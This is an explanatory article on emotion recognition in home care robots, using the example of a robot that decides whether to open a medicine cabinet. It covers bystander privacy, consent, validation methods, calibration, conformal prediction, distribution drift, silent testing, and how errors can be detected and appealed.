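A bystander is anyone within range of the sensors who didn't choose to use the robot, such as a neighbour or a delivery driver. Bystander privacy was a problem before home robots. Saqib, He and colleagues (2025) mention in *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* that people already use smart-home devices to monitor domestic workers and visitors at the door. Bell and colleagues cite a survey of US adults who thought social robots could be useful in living rooms but worried more about guests and children, who might know less about the risks.

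A robot that reads everybody until they object will read most bystanders before they have a chance to. It could instead keep emotion recognition off until someone who has agreed presses a button or wears a small tag, and turn it off again when another person comes in. With a tag, the robot also wouldn't need to scan every visitor's face to find out who had agreed.

### Signals, switches and stored scores

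The people Bell and colleagues interviewed wanted physical privacy controls and signs that a robot was collecting data. A light that comes on during emotion recognition is a cheap way to signal this, but not everyone can see it. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), people with visual impairments described the distress of being watched by a robot without being able to tell. They wanted to know what it was recording and why. A spoken notice would help them if it included the purpose.

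A mode without emotion recognition is more useful than a signal because it gives people a choice. But turning off the program that outputs "agitated" may not be enough. If a general-purpose model still receives clear video of the daughter, her expression could influence its decision without any emotion label. To prevent this, the robot could blur faces and alter voices before the model receives them. *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) studied a related measure, lower camera resolution, with 149 people. Their preferences changed with the robot's distance, and in an automated test, the same resolution generally protected privacy less when the robot was closer. A fixed amount of blur might therefore hide a face across the room but not at the bedside.

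Processing on the device keeps recordings off the maker's servers, which reduces the damage from a leak. It doesn't help a daughter whom the robot wrongly refuses, because the harmful inference happens inside the robot. Researchers have mostly worked on protecting the recordings. Chowdhary, Ingber and Andalibi (2025), in *Technical Solutions to Emotion AI's Privacy Harms*, reviewed 62 papers on protecting privacy in emotion recognition. Researchers treated the input, such as faces or speech, as sensitive in 39 of the papers, but considered the nature of the emotion readings in only six. In two, they altered the data so that software couldn't infer emotions from it, which comes closer to respecting a person's refusal to be read.

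Deleting readings immediately would stop one bad night from affecting the daughter's next visit, but it could also destroy the evidence she needs to challenge a refusal. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the video and the emotion reading after an ordinary request, but keep a short record of any refusal for a few weeks, including the reading if it played a part. She should be able to see that record, correct it and have it deleted.

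If she could see her own score, she could discover that the robot had mistaken her breathlessness for fear. The robot should show it to her privately, since a screen by the bed could reveal to her father how frightened she was. But a thief could use the same feedback to practise seeming calm. If a language model decides whom to trust without producing a score, the robot may have nothing reliable to show her.

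Makers can also turn to a technical standard, IEEE 7014-2024, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published it in June 2024 and offers it for free. It gives guidance on developing, using and retiring systems that imitate aspects of human empathy, and one of its aims is to protect users from bias, abuse and exploitation. The IEEE working group says it covers systems that identify or quantify emotions and cognitive states, so it should apply to a robot that reads fear even if the robot never acts sympathetically.

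In February 2026, IEEE approved an extension, 7014.1, for general-purpose AI that companies market as empathic partners, companions or assistants. Makers can use the two standards as a common starting point, and a care home could require a supplier to follow them. But neither is a law, and the daughter hasn't consented just because a company has adopted one.

### Two objections to asking for consent

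One objection is that people read each other's feelings all the time without asking. If the daughter's brother saw her hands shaking, nobody would expect him to ask her permission before wondering what was wrong.

Prégent replies that people treat an expression as a clue that they may have misunderstood, which leaves room for the other person to explain. An emotion recognition system instead presents a diagnosis. People also use expressions to do more than reveal feelings. Someone can apologise sincerely while still irritated, and a clinician can hide her worry to comfort a patient. If the daughter steadied her voice to reassure her father and the robot correctly announced that she was afraid, it would undo her effort. In *Emotional privacy*, Prégent calls the loss of this control "the defeat of expressive discretion".

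This reply is less convincing against a robot that treats its reading as a guess and asks the daughter what is wrong. People can also be stubborn about first impressions. But the robot also differs from her brother because she can read his face while he reads hers, whereas the robot's face shows whatever its designers chose. Berzuk and colleagues argue that people expect this mutual vulnerability and that social robots don't share it. The objection does show that a robot, like any visitor, shouldn't need permission to respond to sobbing or a cry for help, but it doesn't justify keeping a hidden score.

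The other objection, which is correct, is that consent can't make an invalid inference valid. The daughter's consent can answer a complaint that the robot intruded on her privacy, but if her trembling is no evidence of theft, signing a form doesn't change that. Agreeing to be read also doesn't let her accept the consequences on behalf of her father, who goes without his tablets if the robot misjudges her.

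People sometimes consent to unproven methods, such as an experimental drug in a clinical trial, but researchers have to tell them that the drug is unproven. To be equally honest, the robot's maker would have to tell the daughter that the robot might refuse her because of a reading that is weak evidence of whether she can be trusted to tell the truth, and few people who understood that would agree to be read.

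## How can misreadings be caught in testing and in use?

A robot's maker can tell the daughter how unreliable a reading is only after measuring how often the robot's readings are wrong. That means comparing the readings with what people actually felt. Testers can't observe feelings directly, so they have to use a substitute.

### What to compare a reading with

Testers can choose between four substitutes, and each validates something different.

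| Substitute | What it can validate | What it can't validate |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own report | whether the reading matches what people say they feel | feelings they don't notice or won't admit |
| An emotion the tester tries to induce | whether the software can tell one task or film from another | whether everyone felt the intended emotion |
| Onlookers' labels | whether the reading matches how someone looks or sounds | what that person felt |
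| What the person did later | whether the trust decision was right | whether the reading was right |

Most researchers use onlookers' labels, partly for practical reasons. *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) explains that hiring annotators is easier than collecting self-reports, and that several annotators can label the same moment. Annotators also judge outward behaviour, which is the only evidence the software has.

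Software trained on onlookers' ratings of emotion can be poor at predicting what people say they feel. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained programs on podcast speech that onlookers had rated for valence and arousal. They tested the programs on 273 monologues by people who had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, a program that analysed the voice scored 0.48 for arousal against onlookers' ratings but only 0.03 against the speakers' own. For valence, the best programs reached about 0.35 against the speakers' ratings.

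Agreement on valence rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when a language model classified the topic as personally important to the speaker. That might help with the daughter, since her father's health matters a great deal to her. But valence is only how unpleasant she feels, and a label such as "agitated" depends mostly on arousal.

Onlookers are especially likely to miss fear. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared participants' reports of their own emotions during customer-service conversations with labels from outside annotators, and found low agreement (0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Fear was one of the emotions that, more than 70% of the time, only the participant reported.

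Self-reports have their own problems. *Translating Emotions to Annotations* (2025) reports interviews with people who had watched emotional material while wearing sensors. Those who thought of themselves as emotionally stable responded less to it, and people's views of themselves shaped their reports whatever the intended emotion. One participant was sad at a scene of a soldier leaving by train because it reminded them of a friend in the army. A tester who labels everyone's recording with the intended emotion will miss such differences.

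A careful test would therefore collect several kinds of evidence. Testers could ask the daughter what she felt, have onlookers label the video, and record what she did with the tablets.

### Scoring the reading and the decision separately

A single success rate for the whole robot can hide mistakes that cancel out. If the robot takes a terrified daughter for calm and opens the cabinet, its decision is right but its reading is wrong. Suppose testers make 100 honest requests, with these invented results:

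| | Robot opens the cabinet | Robot refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading correct | 70 | 10 |
| Reading wrong | 15 | 5 |

The robot made the right decision 85% of the time, but 15 of those 85 decisions followed a wrong reading, so its emotion software can't be credited with all of them. Of the 15 refusals, 10 followed a correct reading, so better sensors would not have prevented them.

Testers can also check the second step, the rule that turns feelings into trust, by itself. They give the robot each person's own report of their feelings instead of the software's reading. If the robot's decisions are no better, the rule is at fault.

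### A lie detector at a public fair

In the laboratory, iCub's card game used pupil size to spot invented descriptions. In *Detecting Lies in the Wild*, Pasquali, Rea and Sciutti (2022) tested their method without the robot at the Maker Faire in Rome, a public technology fair, in October 2022. Visitors stood at a laptop wearing eye-tracking glasses and described at least three illustrated cards. They described the first truthfully, made up a description of the second, and chose whether to tell the truth from the third card on. After each free choice, the program guessed whether the description was true or invented, and the visitor said whether the guess was right.

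The program was trained on 409 descriptions recorded in the laboratory. It used the length of each description and six measures of pupil size, including the average, the minimum and how quickly the pupil widened. Pasquali and colleagues ran a fixed version alongside one that updated after every answer from a visitor.

They analysed 515 descriptions from the 146 visitors, after removing outliers and four people who left early. Of these, 269 were invented.

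| Method | Accuracy in the laboratory | Accuracy at the fair |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | 71.8% | 59.1% |
| Version that kept learning | 68.5% | 54.4% |
| Always guessing the commoner answer | 55% | 52% |

The fixed version's lead over simple guessing shrank from about 17 percentage points to 7. Pasquali and colleagues traced the decline to two kinds of drift. The signals had changed, because pupils were narrower at the fair, probably in response to brighter light. The meaning of the signals had also changed, because the difference in average pupil size that iCub had relied on in the laboratory disappeared.

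In the laboratory, the minimum pupil size during a description was larger for invented descriptions than for true ones, but at the fair it was smaller. A program that had learned the laboratory pattern would therefore count a truthful visitor's pupils as evidence of lying. Subtracting the same amount from every measurement to adjust for the brighter light would not fix this, because the direction of the difference would stay the same. The length of a description had been no help in the laboratory, but it became informative at the fair, where invented descriptions took about five and a half seconds longer than true ones.

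Learning from visitors' answers should have helped with both kinds of drift. Pasquali and colleagues point to the learning version's F1 score for detecting inventions, which was 66.3%, compared with 55.2% for the fixed version. But always answering "invented" would have scored 68.6%, so the learning version may mainly have learned to give that answer more often. When the researchers simulated 30 different orders of visitors, the learning version's accuracy averaged 52.9%. Its scores were still rising at the end, and the researchers expect it would have overtaken the fixed version with more visitors. Surendran and Wagner's card-playing program was also slow to adapt when a player's tell changed.

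Learning from people's answers would be harder in a home than at the fair. Visitors to the stand had no reason to hide the truth once the program had guessed, but a thief would tell the robot that its suspicion was mistaken, and a robot that learned from that answer would come to trust thieves more.

### New people, new places

The fair shows why testers should try a robot on people and places that played no part in its training. How different these need to be is easy to underestimate. Wang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Predicting Human Disagreement for Calibrated Dynamic Facial Expression Recognition*, examined a standard collection of about 16,000 film clips. In the usual test, the same actor or film can appear in both the training clips and the test clips. When the researchers kept them apart, their program's accuracy fell only slightly:

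| Test clips | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual test | 71.8% |
| Actors not seen in training | 69.5% |
| Films not seen in training | 68.0% |
| A different collection | 40.2% |

A maker that tested its program only on new actors from the same collection of recordings could wrongly conclude that it worked on strangers. For a care robot, testers could train it in some flats and test it in others, where the lamps, camera angles and visitors are different. They could include tests at night and just after people have climbed the stairs.

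Testers should also report results separately by age, skin tone, language and relevant medical conditions, such as Parkinson's disease. For each group, they should report how often the robot wrongly distrusts people and how often it wrongly trusts them. A robot could refuse older visitors too often and younger ones too rarely, yet have the same overall accuracy for both groups.

### Changing, removing and faking the emotion

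Testing on new people shows how often the robot is wrong, but not whether emotion caused the mistakes. Paired trials can show whether emotion was the cause. An actor makes the same request twice, with the same words, clothes and access code, once calmly and once in visible distress. The tester counts how often the robot's decision changes. Kolli and colleagues used a similar method, editing photographs of faces one feature at a time.

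Suppose a tester plays a robot 200 pairs of recordings, each with a calm and a distressed version. The robot refuses only the distressed version in 30 pairs and only the calm version in 4, so its decision flips in 17% of pairs, mostly against the distressed person. Some flips may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester should also play the robot the same recording twice. If identical recordings produce flips in 2% of pairs, emotion probably explains most of the flips beyond that 2%.

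A change in the robot's behavior between trials is not always a mistake. If the robot is supposed to use emotions only to offer help, it may open the cabinet in both trials and offer to call a nurse in only one, but it should never open the cabinet in one trial and refuse in the other.

Paired trials show whether the emotion reading affects the robot's decisions. To learn whether it improves them, the tester can run a removal test, which compares the harm from the same set of requests with and without the reading. If the robot does no worse without the reading, the maker has no reason to keep it. The 80% detector would fail this test if the robot refused people because of the detector's alarms. The tester can also shuffle the readings so that each visitor gets someone else's. The robot still gets as many "agitated" readings as before, but they contain no information about the person in front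 of it.

Kuzmenko and Shvai ran a removal test, but only on a simulated robot that never misread anyone. With a real robot, testers would also have to disguise the person's face and voice before sending them to a general-purpose model.

Acted displays test whether people can fool the robot. Some testers act relaxed while making requests the robot should refuse, and others make honest requests while shouting or out of breath. Acting suits this test because a thief at the medicine cabinet would be acting too, though it is a poor way to measure how well software recognises real feelings. Some of the actors should know how the robot works and have time to practise on it, since the polygraph research found that preparation can help liars.

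### Confidence that matches accuracy

A poor reading does less harm if it comes with an honest estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. Software is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the readings it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Testers usually sort readings into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of readings in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|.

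For example, suppose a program gives 60 readings with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, or 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, or 60%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Wang and colleagues measured errors of 0.09 to 0.16 for four published programs that read faces. The programs were most overconfident about clips on which people disagreed, where the error reached 0.28. This is partly because developers usually train programs on only the most popular label. Ten people had labelled each clip, but a face that split their votes six, two and two counts the same as one they all agreed on. When Wang and colleagues trained their own program on all the votes, its error was 0.036 overall and 0.07 on the most disputed clips.

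The program lost part of that improvement on a different collection, where its calibration error rose to 0.148, about four times as high. *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) reports an error of about 0.20 for a program tested on speakers who weren't in the training data. Software can therefore be most overconfident when it reads the emotions of strangers.

Wang and colleagues counted the onlookers' most popular label as the correct answer in their test, so even perfect calibration would only describe how a face looks to others.

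### When to give no reading

Well-calibrated software can abstain, meaning that it gives no reading when the reading would be too uncertain. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong reading causes compared with abstaining. Suppose that acting on a wrong reading causes 20 units of harm and asking the person a question instead causes 5. If p is the probability that the reading is correct, using it causes 20(1 − p) units of harm on average. The robot should use it only if that is less than 5, so p must be above 0.75. If the software is overconfident and reports 0.8 when it is right only 60% of the time, the robot will use readings that it should have discarded.

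Wang and colleagues' program uses four warning signs to decide when to abstain: people would probably disagree about the face, the program has little evidence, its answer changes between parts of the clip, or the picture is poor. On the original collection, its error rate fell from 28% to 23% when it skipped the most doubtful tenth of clips, and to 19% when it skipped a fifth. It did less well with emotions missing from its list of seven, abstaining on 41% of those clips and mislabeling the other 59%.

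The reason for the uncertainty also matters. Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, distinguish a face that people would disagree about from an image unlike anything in the training data. They trained five copies of a network and compared their answers. Uncertainty about an ambiguous face shows up inside each copy, while uncertainty about an unfamiliar image shows up as disagreement between copies:

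uncertainty from unfamiliarity = uncertainty of the averaged answer − average uncertainty of the copies.

With just two copies, if both give anger and sadness 50% each, the averaged answer is as uncertain as each copy, so the difference is 0 and the face is probably ambiguous. If one copy is certain of anger and the other of sadness, the averaged answer is again 50% each, but neither copy is uncertain. All the uncertainty then comes from their disagreement, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

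Inoshita and Ueno's system reports an ambiguous face as ambiguous and sends an unfamiliar image to a person. Its estimates of ambiguity correlated fairly well with human disagreement (0.66). Its estimates of unfamiliarity were less dependable. Given one normal image and one badly corrupted one, the system would pick out the corrupted image only about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

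A robot that abstains from reading someone's emotions still has to decide how to handle their request. If it refused everyone it couldn't read, it would penalise people with stiff faces or unfamiliar accents for the software's limitations. It should fall back on the permission and dose checks it uses for everyone else, and testers should measure how often it abstains for each group.

### Sets of possible emotions

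Conformal prediction is a way to turn a program's uncertain answer into a set of answers with a known error rate. Yu, Long and Tang (2025), in *Coverage-Guaranteed Speech Emotion Recognition via Calibrated Uncertainty-Adaptive Prediction Sets*, applied it to emotion in speech. To get sets that contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, a developer could follow these steps:

1. Collect 99 labelled recordings that the program has not trained on.
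2. Give each recording the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the program assigned to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold, q.
4. For each new recording, list every emotion with a probability of at least 1 − q.

Suppose q is 0.85, so the program lists every emotion with a probability of at least 0.15. If it gives the daughter's voice 0.45 for anger, 0.35 for fear, 0.12 for sadness and 0.08 for neutral, the set is {anger, fear}. Unlike the single label "angry", this set shows that fear is also plausible, and it gives the robot a reason to ask what is wrong. In *EmoRouter* (2026), the program answers when its set has at most one label and consults additional kinds of signal when the set has more.

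The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the program is. If the new recording comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set contains the correct label.

An inaccurate program can still meet a target accuracy by listing several possible emotions instead of choosing one. When the programs that Yu and colleagues tested had to choose one of six emotions, they were right only 32% to 43% of the time. For their lists to contain the correct emotion 90% of the time, they typically had to include four or more of the six. On a second dataset with four emotions, some programs listed all four every time, so the lists always contained the correct emotion but gave the robot no information about which one it was.

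### How drift breaks the guarantee

The guarantee fails when new recordings differ from the ones the developer used to set the threshold. Suppose nine in ten of the developer's recordings were of young adults, and the sets contain the correct label for 93% of young adults and 63% of old people. The average is then 90%. In a care home where nine in ten people are old, the sets contain the correct label only 66% of the time. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how sets fall short of their target when harder cases are more common in use than in the developer's data.

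Yu and colleagues saw a similar failure when they set the threshold on one speech collection and tested it on another. Drift can also happen over time in a single place. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) analysed a real dataset in which coverage stayed far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while a modified method stayed close to the target.

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends collecting new labelled examples for each new setting. It also warns that the guarantee is an average over all labels, so the sets could be right about neutral faces nearly always and still be wrong about frightened ones most of the time. Even a few labelled examples may be hard to get for a robot in a private flat, and with fewer than nine, the robot can guarantee 90% only by listing every emotion. Yu and colleagues propose a method that keeps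 adjusting as new recordings arrive, but it needs the correct label after each one, and a care robot rarely learns what a visitor felt.

A drift alarm is a partial solution. It compares recent signals with the training data and warns the operator when they differ. In a case study using COVID-19 data, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that such alarms detected a change in every task but couldn't distinguish harmless changes from disastrous ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to stop using the readings and test them again, but it doesn't measure how bad they have become.

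### Three hundred trials without a mistake

If a maker reports that its robot made no wrongful refusals in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 trials without a mistake would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. With ten requests a day, a 1% rate would mean one wrongful refusal every ten days on average. In general, if there are no failures in n trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so it takes around 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

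This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If ten people made 30 requests each, the maker has learned little about anyone but those ten. The robot could consistently misread one person in four and, with some luck, be tested only on ten people it reads well. Similarly, a robot that wrongly refuses none of 20 people with Parkinson's disease in a test could still wrongly refuse 14% of people with the disease.

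The most dangerous cases are also the rarest. If one honest request in 20 is an emergency, a test with 300 honest requests from everyday use will include only about 15 emergencies. Even if the robot reads all 15 correctly, its failure rate in emergencies could still be 18%. Testers have to stage extra emergencies and should report those results separately from the everyday ones.

Researchers at universities and institutes ran most of the tests described above. Makers publish less on this subject. UBTECH's launch release reports none of these tests for the U1, and Google DeepMind's published robot safety tests don't cover emotion reading. Companies may run other tests privately. The technical records that the EU's AI Act will require from December 2027 could include results from tests like those above.

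### Running the reading silently

Operators can test emotion readings before letting them affect anyone. During the test, the robot acts only on its usual checks of permission and dose, and records what it would have done if it had used the emotion reading.

A silent robot serves everyone who passes the usual checks, so the operator can see what the people it would have refused actually did. At ten requests a day, the robot would get about 300 requests a month, and the 80% detector would have refused about 60 of them. If the family could account for the tablets in all 60 cases, they would know the detector was useless in their home.

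A robot tested silently, reading emotions without acting on them, still needs people's consent. In an EU workplace, the ban on inferring emotions would probably apply even if nobody acted on the results. Silent testing also can't show how people react when a robot treats them with suspicion. For example, questioning can make an honest person more agitated, which makes the robot more suspicious. The operator would have to watch for such reactions once the robot starts acting on its readings, perhaps by letting those readings trigger only offers of help at first.

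### Noticing mistakes from people's reactions

People often frown, laugh or interrupt when a robot does something wrong. Since 2024, researchers have run competitions called ERR@HRI to develop programs that detect robot errors from these reactions. The first, described in *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (2024), used recordings of people talking to a robotic well-being coach.

The second challenge, described by Cao, Parreira and colleagues (2025) in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge*, used 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The organizers built a simple program for entrants to beat, which caught 39.5% of the robots' errors and raised 163 false alarms in 20 test conversations, or nearly one a minute if those conversations were of average length. Two teams did better. Some errors may be impossible to catch from people's reactions, because people didn't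 react to all of them.

A second program looked for moments when people tried to interrupt and correct the robot. It classified 97% of short stretches of conversation correctly, but only about 3% of the stretches contained such a moment, so a program that never detected anything would have scored about the same. In a test that simulated live use, the second program found 29% of these moments.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) made the task more realistic by using webcam videos of people at home. Programs had to work out from the faces of 45 people watching videos whether each video showed a failure at a task, by either a person or a robot. The organisers' program averaged 50.4% accuracy across the two kinds of video on people it hadn't seen before, barely better than chance. Three teams submitted valid programs, and each beat the organisers' program in at least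 one part of the competition.

People's reactions may be more useful when combined with other information. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that combines people's facial movements and speech with their direct feedback and the context of the error. The system worked in real time and detected errors faster than the approach it was compared with, and people preferred it.

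This kind of monitoring has a weakness in a robot that judges trust, because the robot would be using one reading of the daughter's face to check another. If she had Parkinson's disease, the robot could misread her stiff face as hostile and then miss her frustration at being refused. Even if the robot detected her frustration, it might not interpret it correctly. The frustration could mean that the robot had made a mistake, but a robot that already distrusted her might take it as a sign of bad intentions. A safer design would treat an angry reaction to a refusal as a reason to check the refusal, and never as evidence against the person.

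### Correcting the robot

The daughter could point out the mistake if the robot told her what it had inferred. It might say, "You seem upset. Is something wrong?", and she could answer that she had just run up the stairs. The robot should then ignore that reading for the rest of the visit. A thief could give the same answer, but he would gain nothing if he still had to pass the permission and dose checks.

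Even if people rarely correct a robot's readings of their emotions, operators shouldn't assume the readings are accurate. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, most participants who had no experience of service robots still found the adapted apology sincere when the robot had misread their emotions. Most participants preferred the robot that adapted its apology, but they trusted it no more than the one that gave a fixed apology. Because people can like how a robot responds even when it has misread them, operators should occasionally ask them directly what they felt.

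A useful log would record the reading, its confidence, the software version, the robot's decision and the decision it would have made without the reading. The last item matters most because it shows when the reading changed the outcome. The log also needs precise times. The robot in Hong and colleagues' study took 6.82 seconds to get a reading from a model in the cloud, and by then a person may have stopped frowning. If the operator deletes the readings from ordinary requests to protect privacy, it should still keep totals, such as the number of requests and refusals each week, because nobody could calculate an error rate without the total number of requests.

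### Appeals and switching off

Someone the robot refuses needs help immediately, so the robot could offer to connect the daughter to an on-call nurse who can open the cabinet. The nurse should ask about the patient and the prescription before seeing the robot's reading, because she may otherwise just agree with it. The operator can check whether she does by occasionally sending her a staged case in which the robot is clearly wrong. A later appeal should go to someone who can correct the record.

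The operator should also decide in advance when to switch the feature off, because each failure is easy to explain away as it happens. Suppose a care home will accept wrongful refusals in 1% of requests, and switches the feature off if it confirms eight or more in a batch of 300. If the true rate is 1%, the home would expect three wrongful refusals, and the chance of eight or more is only about 1%. If the true rate has risen to 5%, that chance is about 98%.

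This rule works only if the home finds out about the refusals, so it depends on people being able to appeal. It is too slow for emergencies, where a single wrongful refusal should be enough to send the feature back to silent running. Changes such as a software update, a new camera or a move to another room should do the same, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. During silent running, the robot can keep checking permissions and doses, so the old man still gets his tablets.
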